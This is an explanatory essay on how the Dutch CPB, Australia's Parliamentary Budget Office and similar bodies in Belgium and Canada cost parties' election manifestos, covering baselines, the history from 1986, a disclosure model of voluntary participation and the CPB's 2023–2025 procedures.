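# Costing election manifestos in the Netherlands and Australia, and what it offers as a model for monitoring AI developers

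## What it means to cost an election manifesto

Costing an election manifesto means using a stated method to estimate how the plans a party publishes before an election would affect the public budget if the party carried them out. In the Netherlands, a government agency called the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB, after its Dutch name, Centraal Planbureau) has done this since 1986 for parties that choose to take part. Many do, but the law doesn't require it and some refuse. Australia has had a federal Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) since 2012, which costs policies for members of parliament and must publish a report on the parties' promises after each federal election. Whether voluntary scrutiny like the Dutch kind can last also matters outside public finance. For example, much of the outside examination of companies that develop advanced AI systems also depends on their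 consent.

A hypothetical tax cut shows what a voter learns from a costing. A party in a country with a national income of 1,000 billion euros promises to take one percentage point off the lowest rate of income tax. If policy stays as it is, the government will collect 400 billion and spend 420 billion in the last year of the next parliament. This forecast is the baseline, and its deficit is 20 billion, or 2 per cent of national income. The lowest rate applies to 300 billion of income, so the cut would reduce revenue by 3 billion and raise the deficit to 23 billion, or 2.3 per cent. The voter can learn from the party's leaflet that she will pay less tax, and from the costing that the state would borrow 3 billion more that year unless the party names a saving or another tax to cover it. She can also compare that figure with a rival party's plan to spend 3 billion on schools.

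### Baseline, budget effect and wider economic effect

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the party could choose its own, and assumed faster growth that lifted revenue to 405 billion. Its deficit, including the tax cut, would be 18 billion, below the official 20, and the cut would seem to pay for itself. Something similar happened in Belgium in 2014, when researchers at the university KU Leuven and several media outlets checked the programmes of the Flemish parties. According to a review of Belgian election costing by the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, most parties had underestimated the cost of their plans, and most had relied on optimistic growth assumptions. A costing body measures every party against the same baseline, so no party can choose its own.

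Ten years later Belgian voters had such a common yardstick. Before the 2024 election, the country's deficit was on course to reach 5.6 per cent of national income in 2029 if policy did not change. The Brussels Times' *Balancing the budget and a millionaire's tax* reported that it would reach 7.55 per cent under the proposals submitted by the far-right party Vlaams Belang, and 6.39 per cent under those of the Christian Democratic CD&V. The difference from the baseline, almost two percentage points for Vlaams Belang, is the part attributable to the party's proposals.

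The 3 billion euro cost of the invented tax cut leaves out how people would respond to it. Some would work longer hours because they keep more of each extra euro, and the tax on those earnings might bring back 0.4 billion, reducing the cost to 2.6 billion. That 0.4 billion is an assumption somebody has to choose. Staff of the Australian office wrote on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that such assumptions should be the same for similar policies, have empirical evidence behind them and draw on expert advice. Consistency matters most at election time, when rival parties often promise nearly the same thing and different assumptions would favour one of them for no good reason.

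All this is still the budget effect, meaning the change in what the state collects, spends and borrows. Wider economic effects are changes in the economy itself, such as in growth, employment and household purchasing power. In the example, families spend part of their tax cut, shops sell more, and national income ends up 2 billion above the baseline. Voters may care about that for its own sake, but it also affects the budget. If the state collects 40 cents of every extra euro of income, it recovers another 0.8 billion and the tax cut costs only 1.8 billion. The same promise now has three cost estimates, 3, 2.6 and 1.8 billion, and each is correct for the effects it includes. The last is the most open to dispute because it requires a model of the whole economy.

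Dutch and Belgian economists take that last step, but their Australian and Canadian counterparts do not. The choice changes what politicians have to answer for. Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former Dutch politician, recalled at a 2019 conference on election costings that opponents had once confronted him with a CPB finding that his party's manifesto would reduce employment. A costing of the budget alone could not have produced that finding. At the same conference, the newspaper journalist Frank Hendrickx said he had learned from the CPB's work how strongly a flat tax affects income inequality, and that he now asked its supporters whether they accepted that effect. The CPB described the conference in *Checking election promises is important to voters* (2019).

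These figures are not forecasts of what will happen after the vote, if only because a party may never get to carry out its plans. They are also uncertain estimates. In its pre-election report on the participating parties' plans, *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* ("Charted Choices", 2023), the CPB advised readers to give more weight to the direction and relative size of the differences between parties than to the exact outcomes. A careful reader would treat estimated deficits of 2.9 and 3.0 per cent as equal.

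### The CPB and the PBO

The economist Jan Tinbergen, later a Nobel laureate, founded the CPB in September 1945. It is formally part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, which funds it but does not direct its findings. It sets its own research agenda and takes requests from the government, parliament and political parties. It also produces the economic forecasts on which Dutch governments build their budgets, one in March and one in September, and in practice a cabinet cannot replace them with more optimistic figures of its own. The baseline against which the CPB measures a manifesto therefore reflects its own view of the economy. The CPB's *Elections 2023* (2023) describes costing as an opportunity it offers to parties, and warns that the results are not a voting guide because voters may care about more than economic consequences. The CPB counts only the manifesto measures that it expects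 to be technically and legally feasible.

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) came out of the bargaining after the 2010 election, in which no party won a majority. It is an independent department of the Parliament with its own statutory functions. A parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, oversees it, and senators can question it in their regular hearings on public spending. Its funding comes from the federal budget, where it has to compete for money without a minister to argue its case. Parkinson (2026), in *Independent post-election review of the Parliamentary Budget Office 2025-26*, judged that this puts it at a significant disadvantage and that its present budget cannot meet the rising demand for its work. Any senator or member of the House of Representatives may ask it for a costing and may keep both the request and the answer confidential.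 During the caretaker period, the weeks around an election when the government avoids major decisions, the PBO costs only policies that a party or an independent member has already announced, and it must publish both the request and the result.

Unlike the CPB, the PBO may not make economic forecasts or give policy advice. By law it must take its baseline from the government's most recent economic update, so that its costings are comparable with those of the public service. It can extend those figures, and each year it uses them to project the budget ten years ahead. Officials in the Treasury and the Department of Finance advise ministers on whether a proposal is worth having and how it compares with others. The PBO instead asks a member of parliament what the proposal is meant to do and how it would work, then reports the cost. If the member changes the design, the PBO can cost the new version,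 but it will not suggest one. It also declines to cost a policy in the name of a party that has not taken part, which stops one party from commissioning an unflattering estimate of another's plan.

Some critics of the ban on forecasting argue that an independent office's forecasts would avoid the suspicion of political interference that a government's own forecasts attract. The Australian Labor Party promised before the 2019 election to give the PBO this task, but the promise had gone from its platform by 2022. Parkinson advised against changing the mandate, arguing that it would add little and could politicise the office. This argument has some force for costing in particular. If the Treasury is too optimistic about growth, every party's deficit looks too small, but the ranking of the parties mostly stays the same. The ban does, however, prevent the PBO from saying that the Treasury's forecasts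 are wrong.

### Three designs

Costing schemes differ most in who decides whether a manifesto is costed and when voters see the result. The Dutch scheme is voluntary, and its results come out before the vote. Parties submit their plans, the CPB works through them with each party over several rounds, and it publishes the results in Charted Choices shortly before polling day. In 2023 it published them on 8 November, two weeks before the election. A party that does not take part is left out of the comparison but faces no other consequence.

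Australia combines a voluntary costing service before the election with a compulsory report after it. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who heads the PBO, must publish the Election Commitments Report within 30 days of the end of the caretaker period, or by a week before the new parliament first sits if that is later. It covers every party with at least five members of parliament, and these parties cannot opt out. Smaller parties and independents may choose to be included. The report gives the cost of each promise that would materially affect the budget, and the promises' combined effect over the forward estimates, the Australian term for the current budget year and the three after it. The officer consults the parties on the list of promises but decides what goes in, and leaves out announcements too vague to cost. Because the report comes after the election, voters see the full cost of the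 promises only once they have voted.

Belgian legislators took the idea of costing manifestos from the Netherlands, where it is voluntary, and made it compulsory before elections. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi relatif au chiffrage par le Bureau fédéral du Plan* (2014), which became the law of 22 May 2014, requires every party with a seat in the Chamber or in a regional or community parliament to have its list of priorities costed by the Federal Planning Bureau, the Belgian counterpart of the CPB. Other parties can request the same service. The legal definition of a costing covers public finances, the purchasing power and employment of different income groups, social security, the environment and mobility. The bill sets no penalty for a party that submits nothing.

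Belgium changed its law before anyone had used it. The original version would have opened the service to 68 parties at the 2014 election, more than the Planning Bureau could handle, and in 2018 the governing majority cut it back. Parties outside the Chamber lost the right to request costings, and those in it would each submit three to five priorities. In the committee debate, recorded in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 22 mai 2014* (Lahaye-Battheu, 2018), Stefaan Van Hecke of the greens expected parties to submit only priorities that they already knew would come out well. Monica De Coninck, a Flemish socialist, objected that voters could hardly compare parties whose lists covered different subjects. Servais Verherstraeten, who co-wrote the bill, had said when introducing it that one priority could include a range of measures, and that a party which left out a central and expensive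 promise would be circumventing the law. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives passed the *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 22 mai 2014* by 87 votes to none, with 52 abstentions, including De Coninck and Van Hecke.

The first Belgian exercise, in 2019, supported part of the criticism. Parties had to submit their priorities 115 days before the election. They received a first estimate 75 days before it and could comment until 45 days before, and the Planning Bureau published the results 30 days before the vote. The bureau assessed more than 300 measures. Parties had to take part but had a good deal of say over what they submitted; one submitted 3 measures and another 47. When the bureau could not make its own estimate, it printed the party's figure and marked it as unvalidated. The OECD, which reviewed the exercise at the bureau's request, called for the costed priorities to be more comparable.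 It also found that parties widely believed the exercise had improved transparency and regarded the bureau's work as credible and non-partisan. In 2024 the bureau costed 301 measures, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium in Brief*.

Canada also began in 2019, with a voluntary service for parties. Its Parliamentary Budget Office, which has the same name as Australia's, estimates how each measure a party submits would affect the budget, allowing for changes in behaviour and interactions between measures. Unlike the Australian office, it produces its own economic and fiscal outlook, which the OECD describes as the baseline for its election costings. Jason Jacques, who worked on the first round, told the 2019 conference that he had expected a dull job of interest only to political parties, and was stunned by the attention the results received, especially those for a proposed wealth tax.

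| Country | First costing | Who must take part | What the office costs | Effects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1986 | Nobody | The manifesto as a whole | Budget and wider economy |
| Australia | 2013 | Nobody before the vote; afterwards the PBO must report on every party with five or more members | Single policies before the vote, all material promises after it | Budget |
| Belgium | 2019 | Parties with seats in the Chamber | Three to five priorities per party | Budget and wider economy |
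| Canada | 2019 | Nobody | Measures that a party submits | Budget |

These four are still the exceptions. Independent fiscal institutions, public bodies that analyse government finances without taking instructions on their findings, spread quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, and 29 of the 38 OECD countries now have at least one. The OECD's *Government at a Glance 2025* covers 35 such institutions, of which 4 (11 per cent) produce election costings and 25 analyse the long-term sustainability of public finances. The workload is probably one reason so few do costings. Igor Lebrun of the Belgian Planning Bureau told the 2019 conference that his colleagues had put other tasks aside and postponed holidays to finish their first costing, while politicians compared it with the latest Dutch edition, which drew on more than thirty years' practice.

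## How Dutch manifesto costing spread, 1986 to 2012

Dutch manifesto costing began in April 1985, a little over a year before the next general election, when the Christian Democratic CDA asked the CPB how its draft manifesto would affect the budget and the economy. The CDA was governing with the VVD, a right-wing liberal party. The Labour Party (PvdA), then in opposition, made a similar request, and the VVD followed in the autumn. Together the three parties held 128 of the 150 seats in the lower house. According to *Van woord tot akkoord* (Bolhuis 2018), a doctoral thesis on the costings, the parties asked for confidential reports so that they would know what to expect from their own plans.

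In the early 1980s the CPB had already repeatedly costed the alternative budgets with which the PvdA opposed the government. Four parties had wanted their manifestos costed before the 1981 election, but the CPB lacked the time, and the Ministry of Finance helped them with simpler calculations. *‘Je telt pas mee als je “meetelt”’* (Albers, 2021), a master's thesis that draws on newspapers and archives, traces how the private requests of 1985 became public. In June of that year newspapers reported that the CDA's draft would push up unemployment. The CPB replied that it had only done a bookkeeping exercise and that a real projection would have to wait for its new medium-term forecast. In January 1986 the VVD leader, Ed Nijpels, called on the CDA and the PvdA to publish their results when they got them. He said that if they did not, they were evidently hiding something.

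Both did publish, though Albers doubts that Nijpels was the reason, since everyone knew the CPB was working on the figures. The PvdA presented its results on 2 May 1986, the CDA on 9 May and the VVD a week later, days before the vote on 21 May. The CPB expected unemployment to fall to 470,000 under the PvdA's plans, 510,000 under the CDA's and about 520,000 under the VVD's. The economics journal ESB (1986) set out the choices behind the results. The PvdA wanted net savings of 3 billion guilders and 12 billion in extra taxes and other revenue. The VVD wanted 13 billion in savings and 4 billion in extra revenue, and the CDA was in between. After the election the CPB combined the three analyses in a 16-page typed document.

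Seven parties asked to have their manifestos costed in 1986, although the usual count is three. The other four were the social-liberal party D66 and three small Christian parties. The minister responsible for the CPB approved their requests, and the CPB did the simpler bookkeeping exercise for them, but none of the four published it or went on to have the wider economic effects estimated. Albers guessed that D66 probably ran out of time, and that the small Christian parties may have lacked the staff to supply the figures or seen little point because they did not expect to join coalition talks.

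### Why the large parties agreed

The Netherlands had come through a severe recession, and high unemployment dominated the campaign. The parties proposed different remedies, and each had to persuade voters that its own would work. Governing and opposition parties had both used CPB estimates to do this since the late 1970s. The PvdA had an extra reason to use them, because its opponents had dismissed its economic programme in 1981 as far too optimistic, and the party concluded in its own review that this was a main cause of its loss of seats. Albers interprets the 1986 costing partly as a message to the other large parties that the PvdA was fit to govern again.

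Dutch governments are coalitions, so every manifesto is also an opening position in negotiations. In 1982 an official advisory group on the budget urged coalition negotiators to be clearer about what they were agreeing to. A party that campaigned on unrealistic plans risked having to drop them a few weeks after the election. All three parties changed their plans after talking to the CPB.

Jack Birner, who wrote about the origins of the practice in 2020, also credited the parties' research institutes and the high quality of Dutch economic journalism. Albers is sceptical about both. The requests came from members of parliament or manifesto committees, and he found no trace of the research institutes in the archives. Flip de Kam, who had interviewed politicians about their manifestos in 1981, told him that fear of critical journalists was probably not the only motive.

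Nobody in the 1986 campaign accused the parties without a costing of having something to hide. Nijpels had made that accusation against two rivals, but both had already asked for a costing. There was not yet a norm that made going without one damaging to a party's reputation.

### From three parties to ten

Bolhuis lists the participants at each election. The seat totals up to 2002 come from Albers and the later ones from the official election results.

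| Election | Parties with a costing | New participants | Seats these parties won, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 3 | PvdA, CDA, VVD | 133 (89%) |
| 1989 | 4 | D66 | 137 (91%) |
| 1994 | 5 | GroenLinks | 131 (87%) |
| 1998 | 5 | None | 137 (91%) |
| 2002 | 8 | SP, ChristenUnie, SGP | 122 (81%) |
| 2003 | 0 | The CPB did no costing | – |
| 2006 | 8 | None | 139 (93%) |
| 2010 | 9 | PVV | 148 (99%) |
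| 2012 | 10 | DPK | 146 (97%) |

The CPB costed no manifestos for the January 2003 election because the government had fallen only in October 2002, and the bureau did not think it could do the work responsibly in so short a time. Apart from that year, no party that had joined dropped out during this period while it still contested elections. The PVV, Geert Wilders's right-wing populist party, did not take part when it first stood in 2006, but had its manifesto costed in 2010 and 2012. It stayed out in 2017, and DutchNews' *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* (2023) reported that more parties refused in 2023.

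After every election from 1986 to 2012, parliament included at least one party without a costed manifesto. Coverage before a vote was most complete in 2002, when every party then in parliament took part, but the Lijst Pim Fortuyn (LPF), a new populist party without a costing, won 26 seats in that election. In 2012 the only parties to win seats without a costing were the Party for the Animals and the pensioners' party 50Plus, with four seats between them. DPK, a small breakaway from the PVV, had its manifesto costed that year but won no seats.

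The CPB also changed how it published the results. In 1986 each party had announced its own figures on its own date. In 1989 the CPB put the four analyses into one report, so anyone could see which parties were missing, and released it on 23 August, two weeks before polling day. From 1994 it also published after the parties had made their manifestos public, too late for them to copy its figures into a financial annex, as they had in 1986. Bolhuis describes this as a shift from a service to parties towards a service to voters and the press.

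GroenLinks, a new alliance of small left-wing parties, went without a costing in the 1989 election. Its leader, Ria Beckers, objected that the CPB's models left out environmental damage and so passed the burden on to the future. Her rivals did not address this argument. Wim Kok of the PvdA told her that castles in the air are expensive to maintain, and Hans van Mierlo of D66 called her party's plans unaffordable. GroenLinks won six seats, fewer than it had hoped, and its campaign review concluded that the lack of a costing had hurt it badly. Albers doubts that many voters cared about the costing itself and thinks the damage came from what rivals and newspapers made of its absence.

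Even so, GroenLinks nearly refused a second time. In March 1993 an internal economic commission advised against a costing because it objected to the CPB's models. It proposed instead an independent panel of experts that would also judge environmental effects, though it admitted that such a panel would never attract as much publicity as the CPB. GroenLinks suggested the idea to the PvdA and D66, without result. In October the party's board voted 7 to 4 to have the manifesto costed. Opponents argued that the party could not repair the damage from a bad result, while others thought that having no result would look even worse. GroenLinks adapted some of its plans to get an acceptable outcome, and then lost one seat at the 1994 election.

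The three parties that joined in 2002 had similar concerns. An official of the Socialist Party (SP), a radical left party that regarded the models as right-wing, said he wanted to make it a little harder for opponents to dismiss its plans as foolish. The ChristenUnie wanted voters to be able to compare it with other parties. The SGP, a small and strictly Protestant party, had meant to stay out again but joined because the ChristenUnie, its closest competitor for votes, was taking part. The SGP lacked the means to answer all the CPB's questions, so the CPB's *Charting choices 2003-2006* (2002) covers only the budget part of its plans. Four years later, in *Charting choices 2008-2011*, the CPB called the exercise "somewhat of a tradition" (van Opstal 2006).

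### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) explained why people might volunteer information that no law requires them to disclose. Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie. A buyer who understands this should be suspicious of silence, because a seller with good news would have shared it.

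The argument carries over to manifestos if quality means something the audience wants and a costing can reveal, such as whether the sums add up. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, parties are spread evenly along the scale, and a costing is free. If no party takes part, the audience expects 0.5 from each of them, so every party above 0.5 gains by having its manifesto costed. The remaining parties now average 0.25, and once the audience realises this, those between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by taking part too. The average of the rest drops to 0.125, and the process repeats until practically every party takes part, even those with poor manifestos, because staying out makes them look worse than they are.

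This argument assumes that a costing places no burden on parties and that everyone draws conclusions from a party's silence. Both assumptions are too strong for Dutch politics. Laura van Geest and Johannes Hers of the CPB wrote in The Irish Times' *The price of going Dutch on election manifestos* that the exercise takes about three and a half months and covers an average of about 250 measures per party. So suppose taking part places a burden c on a party, measured on the same scale as quality. A share s of the audience distrusts silence and correctly infers the average quality of the silent parties. The rest ignore the silence and assume those parties are of overall average quality, 0.5.

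There will then be a borderline party, with quality t, that does equally well either way. Better parties take part and worse ones stay silent. If the borderline party takes part, everyone learns its quality and it pays the cost, which leaves it with t − c. If it stays silent, the distrustful share s knows that silent parties lie somewhere between 0 and t and expects the midpoint, t/2. The remaining share, 1 − s, expects 1/2. On average the audience credits the party with s × t/2 + (1 − s) × 1/2. Since the party does equally well either way, the two results must be equal:

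t − c = s × t/2 + (1 − s)/2

Doubling both sides gives:

2t − 2c = s × t + 1 − s

Moving everything with t in it to the left and everything else to the right gives t × (2 − s) = 2c + 1 − s, and so:

t = (2c + 1 − s) / (2 − s)

Because quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, t is also the share of parties that stay silent. At a cost of 0.1, t is 0.2 / 1 = 0.20 if the whole audience distrusts silence (s = 1), so four in five parties take part. If half the audience does (s = 0.5), t is 0.7 / 1.5, or about 0.47, and just over half the parties take part. If nobody does (s = 0), t is 1.2 / 2 = 0.60, and parties take part only if their quality exceeds the average by more than the cost.

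With half the audience distrustful, 47% of parties would stay silent. Making the costing free (c = 0) would reduce that share to 33%, while making the whole audience distrustful would reduce it to 20%.

Voters disagree about whether, say, lower unemployment is worth a larger deficit, but the model assumes that everyone ranks manifestos in the same way. Beckers did not think a CPB result measured the quality of her manifesto at all. The model also ignores that a costing is harder for some parties than for others, so a party as small as the SGP could have been absent simply because it was short of staff. And the GroenLinks commission had to guess its result, whereas a party in the model knows its result in advance. These complications give an audience some reason to excuse silence, which makes it less likely that a voluntary practice will reach everyone.

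### Do people distrust silence enough?

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each pair of participants, the sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to the receiver or say nothing. Senders could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing.

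Senders showed high numbers and kept low ones to themselves, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. The senders' expectations about these guesses were accurate on average, so those with low numbers had good reason to keep quiet. Receivers did become more suspicious when the researchers repeatedly gave them feedback.

There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied films that studios released without first showing them to critics. These films tended to be worse than average, as a suspicious audience would expect. Yet the researchers estimated that withholding a film from critics raised its revenue in American cinemas by 10 to 30 per cent. Studios withheld only 7 per cent of films, as if they thought audiences were more suspicious than they were. This was not an experiment,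 so differences between the films could account for part of the effect. But it suggests that the formula omits a factor, because what a studio or a party does depends on how it thinks people will read its silence, and it may be wrong. GroenLinks joined the Dutch exercise because it believed that staying out had lost it votes, whether or not this was true.

### Voters and coalition partners

The evidence is weak that Dutch voters punish parties for not having their manifestos costed. Bolhuis found that between 1986 and 2017, parties with a costing lost 0.74 seats on average from one election to the next, while parties without one gained 2.22. He warns against reading this as a penalty for taking part, because the CDA and the PvdA, which always took part, were in long-term decline. The correlation between a party's results in the costing and its change in seats was close to zero, between −0.01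 and 0.10 for the seven measures he tried, including employment, the budget balance and purchasing power.

Bolhuis thinks parties may have taken part to avoid a damaging story in the press. His examples up to 2012 do not fit this well, since they all concern parties that did take part. In 2012, the costing revealed that the SP planned to raise the state pension age for some people depending on income. The party had been well ahead in the polls but ended up with the same number of seats as before. Such cases show that taking part also carried a risk. GroenLinks in 1989 is a better example, because press attention worked against the party when it did not take part.

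Bolhuis concludes that a costing had become a de facto requirement for entering government. Parties entered coalition talks 33 times between 1986 and 2017, and 32 of those times they had a costing. The exception was the LPF in 2002, which had won too many seats to ignore. Of the parties that won seats, 53 per cent of those with a costing joined the talks, against 3 per cent of those without one.

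That is probably too strong. The parties that took part from the beginning were the largest and the usual members of governments, so they would have received invitations anyway. The parties' own behaviour is better evidence. The SP acknowledged that it joined to look politically mature to the other parties. In 1998 the CPB estimated that the CDA's plans would create about a quarter as many jobs as those of the governing parties, and D66's leader in parliament then said it was almost impossible to work with the CDA.

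Van Geest and Hers wrote that costings also make coalition talks much easier, because the parties already know what each other's measures would cost. Since the 1980s negotiators have asked the CPB to cost the coalition agreement with the same methods, so a party whose manifesto was costed already knows how the process works. Party leaders meet in these talks after every election and learn how serious their rivals' plans were. This resembles the repeated feedback that made the laboratory players more suspicious, which ordinary voters get very little of.

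The environmental costing, which parties can request alongside the CPB's economic one, has never carried as much weight. In 2002 the CDA and the VVD both opted out of it, then formed the next government with the LPF. The VVD had objected that any analysis beyond the economic one was too political. In 2010 and 2012 the CPB and the environmental planning agency PBL published joint reports, and a party that wanted the economic analysis had to accept the environmental one as well. When the agencies separated the two costings again in 2017, eleven parties signed up for the economic one and only seven for the environmental one.

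## How the CPB turns a manifesto into figures

For the 2025 election, the CPB and the environmental planning agency PBL again worked together on a report, the CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (2025). Published that October, it compares the effects of ten parties' plans on the budget, the economy, household incomes, greenhouse gases and nitrogen pollution. The CPB costs a list of measures that each party submits, not the party's published manifesto. It assumes that the next government could carry out nearly everything on the list within its four-year term, although it calls this assumption unrealistic.

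### The invitation and the list

The CPB lacks the staff to cost every party's plans. In 2023, when 26 parties stood for election, it invited only those that had won seats at the previous election, as in 2021. After inviting parties, the CPB publishes a starting memorandum with the rules, assumptions and deadlines. The dates below come from its *Startnotitie Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023), apart from the first, which comes from its final report. The schedule was tighter than usual because the government had fallen that summer.

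| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 July | The CPB invites the parties |
| 2 August | The CPB publishes the starting memorandum |
| 9 August | Deadline for parties to sign up |
| 17 August | The CPB publishes the baseline |
| 21 August, noon | Parties submit their lists of measures |
| 14–18 September | The CPB discusses each list with the party |
| 26 September | Each party receives the budget effects of its measures |
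| 29 September | Parties submit their definitive lists |
| 23 October | Each party receives its full results |
| 25 October | Last marginal changes |
| 3 November | Each party receives its draft chapter to check for factual errors |
| 8 November | The CPB publishes the report |

The process took eleven weeks from the first list to publication. That leaves no time to study a large reform that nobody has costed before, so the CPB offers to analyse such plans outside the election season. In 2023 it reserved the right to turn them down if they first arrived during the campaign.

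A manifesto can promise cheaper childcare in one sentence, but the list has to include the subsidy, the change and the amount. Each measure gets a code. In 2023, the CPB published VVD_223, the VVD's proposal to cancel a planned reform that would have refunded 96 per cent of childcare costs to everyone. The baseline already included the reform, so cancelling it counted as a saving of 2.3 billion euros. VVD_209 would freeze the limits used to calculate rent allowances and save 1.2 billion.

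A promise that a party leaves off its list of measures does not affect the CPB's figures for that party, however prominent it was in the manifesto. The party can change the list after the CPB has started work, for example when a party congress amends the manifesto. The CPB prints the measures at the back of the report, so readers can compare them with the manifesto. After the election, it took a similar approach to the new government's coalition agreement, using the agreement's budget annex (CPB, 2026).

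### Confidential talks and two chances to revise

Each party deals with one contact person at the CPB, who passes on questions in both directions. Much of the early work is finding out what the party wants. In 2025 the CPB offered more help with this than before, because parties often find it hard to estimate the consequences of a particular policy design. The party always had to state the aim, and CPB staff helped only with the details. The Australian PBO would not give parties this much help.

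The CPB's talks with the parties are secret. While they last, it does not disclose which parties are taking part, although it reserves the right to respond if a party leaks something. It often needs information from the tax authority or a ministry, and it asks by describing the measure without naming the party. The exception is PBL, whose staff joined some of the meetings with parties in 2025. In 2023 the CPB also borrowed staff from the Ministry of Finance and two health bodies, under a contract that bound them to secrecy.

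Parties can revise their lists of measures twice, first after seeing the budget effects and again after seeing the other effects, including those on employment and purchasing power. A party might lower a subsidy that turned out too expensive, or drop a measure with an unforeseen side effect. The changes have to be small, and smaller still the second time. The CPB regards this chance to revise as one of the main benefits of the exercise, and argues that parties would not explore options openly if outsiders could watch.

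The 2023 rules also let a party withdraw at any time. Combined with the secrecy, this meant that a party could leave after seeing its results, and the CPB would not announce that it had ever taken part. Signing up was therefore less risky for a party worried about a bad result than the GroenLinks commission feared in 1993. But it also made absences harder to interpret, because the public couldn't tell a party that never signed up from one that saw its figures and withdrew.

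### Which measures count

The CPB ignores measures that would change the budget by less than 200 million euros a year. The limit was 100 million in 2021. The CPB doubled it for *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023), citing the early election, but kept the higher limit in 2025. Two hundred million is less than 0.04 per cent of Dutch public spending, so omitting one measure hardly matters. But a party with twenty plans of 150 million each would have 3 billion euros of promises left out of the costing. In 2023 the CPB let each party bundle smaller spending plans into a single item of 200 million. In 2025 it made an exception for binding rules on greenhouse gases and nitrogen, which can cost the state almost nothing and still cut emissions substantially.

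The national government must also be able to carry out the measure by itself. This excludes anything that needs an EU decision, though the CPB accepts some agreements with local authorities and private organisations. The CPB also caps unspecified cuts to subsidies and the civil service. Otherwise, a party could balance its budget by promising to save billions on officials without saying which work would stop.

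Some plans are too complicated for the CPB to cost. In 2025 it left out certain complex measures it had never costed before, or agreed with the party on a simpler version. In a few cases it listed the plan without an amount, to show what the party intended. In 2023 it could not put a figure on a capital gains tax proposed by JA21, a conservative party, and described the likely effects in words. In February 2026 it said in reply to questions that it still had not worked out how a full capital gains tax would affect the budget.

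The CPB applies only a light test of whether a measure is legal and practicable. In its 2023 memorandum it said that it would usually assume a measure could work even when practical problems made that unlikely, because otherwise its own judgement would decide too much of what parties could propose. It excluded only what was impossible within the term, such as a complex infrastructure project or something clearly under European authority, and mentioned serious risks in the text. Parties don't choose when their measures start, because the CPB assumes that all of them begin in the first year and phase in gradually, reaching full effect by the last.

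This is far from realistic for a large tax reform. The Dutch tax authority and the agencies that pay benefits and pensions would need many years to adapt their systems, and several reforms at once would take even longer. The CPB accepts the distortion to make parties' intentions visible and comparable, and warns that the results are therefore not forecasts.

The CPB drops the assumption once there is a coalition agreement, and tries to account for when measures will start and what the agencies can manage. In February 2026 it published such an analysis with PBL, *Analyse Coalitieakkoord 2026-2030*, which covers the new government's higher defence spending and its savings on health care and social security. A party's pre-election figures and those for the coalition it joined therefore come from different methods. A measure may look smaller in the second document only because the CPB expects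 it to start later.

### The common baseline and the budget effect

The CPB took the baseline for the 2025 edition from its August forecast, which combined expected growth and inflation with policies the government had already announced. On this baseline, the deficit would reach 2.5 per cent of national income in 2030. The economy would grow by 1.3 per cent a year and median purchasing power by 0.6 per cent. Public debt would rise to 126 per cent of national income by 2060, mainly because an ageing population needs more care.

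Even a shared baseline involves choices. For the climate analysis, the agencies assumed 30 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2040, rather than the 20 in PBL's own outlook, because they expected the extra capacity to need very little public money. They also kept a carbon levy on industry in the baseline, although the government had recently suspended it.

Against this baseline, the CPB calculates what each measure would cost or raise in 2030, at 2026 prices. The estimate includes the direct response of the people affected. The size of these responses is often uncertain, and outside its models the CPB mostly uses rules of thumb.

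### The model runs

After the first revision, the CPB uses several models to estimate how the whole package would affect the economy, often using the results of one as input for another. One of them, Mimosi, contains a representative sample of 100,000 Dutch households. The CPB applies the new taxes, benefits and allowances to each household to see who gains and who loses, which gives the figures for purchasing power and poverty.

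Another model, Micsim, simulates how many days a week the members of a household would choose to work and how many days of childcare they would use, based on how people responded to past changes in their net income. In 2025, for example, JA21 planned to replace nearly all allowances and tax credits with a payment to every household, and to abolish the tax credit for people in work. This would reduce the financial gain from working rather than staying at home, mostly for the second earner in a couple. The CPB estimated that total hours worked would end up 1.4 per cent lower, which it converts to almost 120,000 full-time jobs.

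These results go into Saffier, a model of the whole Dutch economy, together with the changes in public spending and house prices. Saffier's wage equation matters a great deal because wages affect prices, spending and tax revenue. In the model, if the government raises employers' contributions, employers recover part of the increase through lower wages. If it raises income tax, workers demand higher wages to make up for some of it. Higher unemployment benefits also push wages up, because workers have less to fear from losing their jobs and can bargain harder.

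The CPB runs Saffier for each party's package as a whole, so it can't attribute a change in growth to a single measure. It does report how much of the effect on the deficit comes from the measures themselves and how much from the economy's response. D66's measures alone would worsen the budget balance by 0.8 per cent of national income, but the extra spending would increase growth and tax revenue, which would recover 0.5 percentage points. The deficit in 2030 would be 2.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. For JA21, the economy's response would increase the deficit, which would reach 3.6 per cent.

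The CPB left out the long-term figures in 2023 to save time but restored them in 2025, with debt in 2060 as the main one. The VVD's plans would bring it down from 126 to 107 per cent of national income, partly by raising the state pension age. The plans of NSC, a centrist party that took part for the first time, would raise it to 154 per cent.

PBL's contribution had changed as well. In 2023 it published its own report, and only five of the eight participating parties signed up for it. In 2025 it rated all ten on climate and nitrogen. Nitrogen emissions damage protected nature and can hold up building permits, and the legal target for 2035 is to cut them to about 60 per cent below their 2019 level. In the baseline, emissions of ammonia, the form of nitrogen that comes mainly from farms, fall by about 25 per cent. A party gets the highest score if its measures would bring the reduction to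 more than 42 per cent, so a party with that score could still miss the target.

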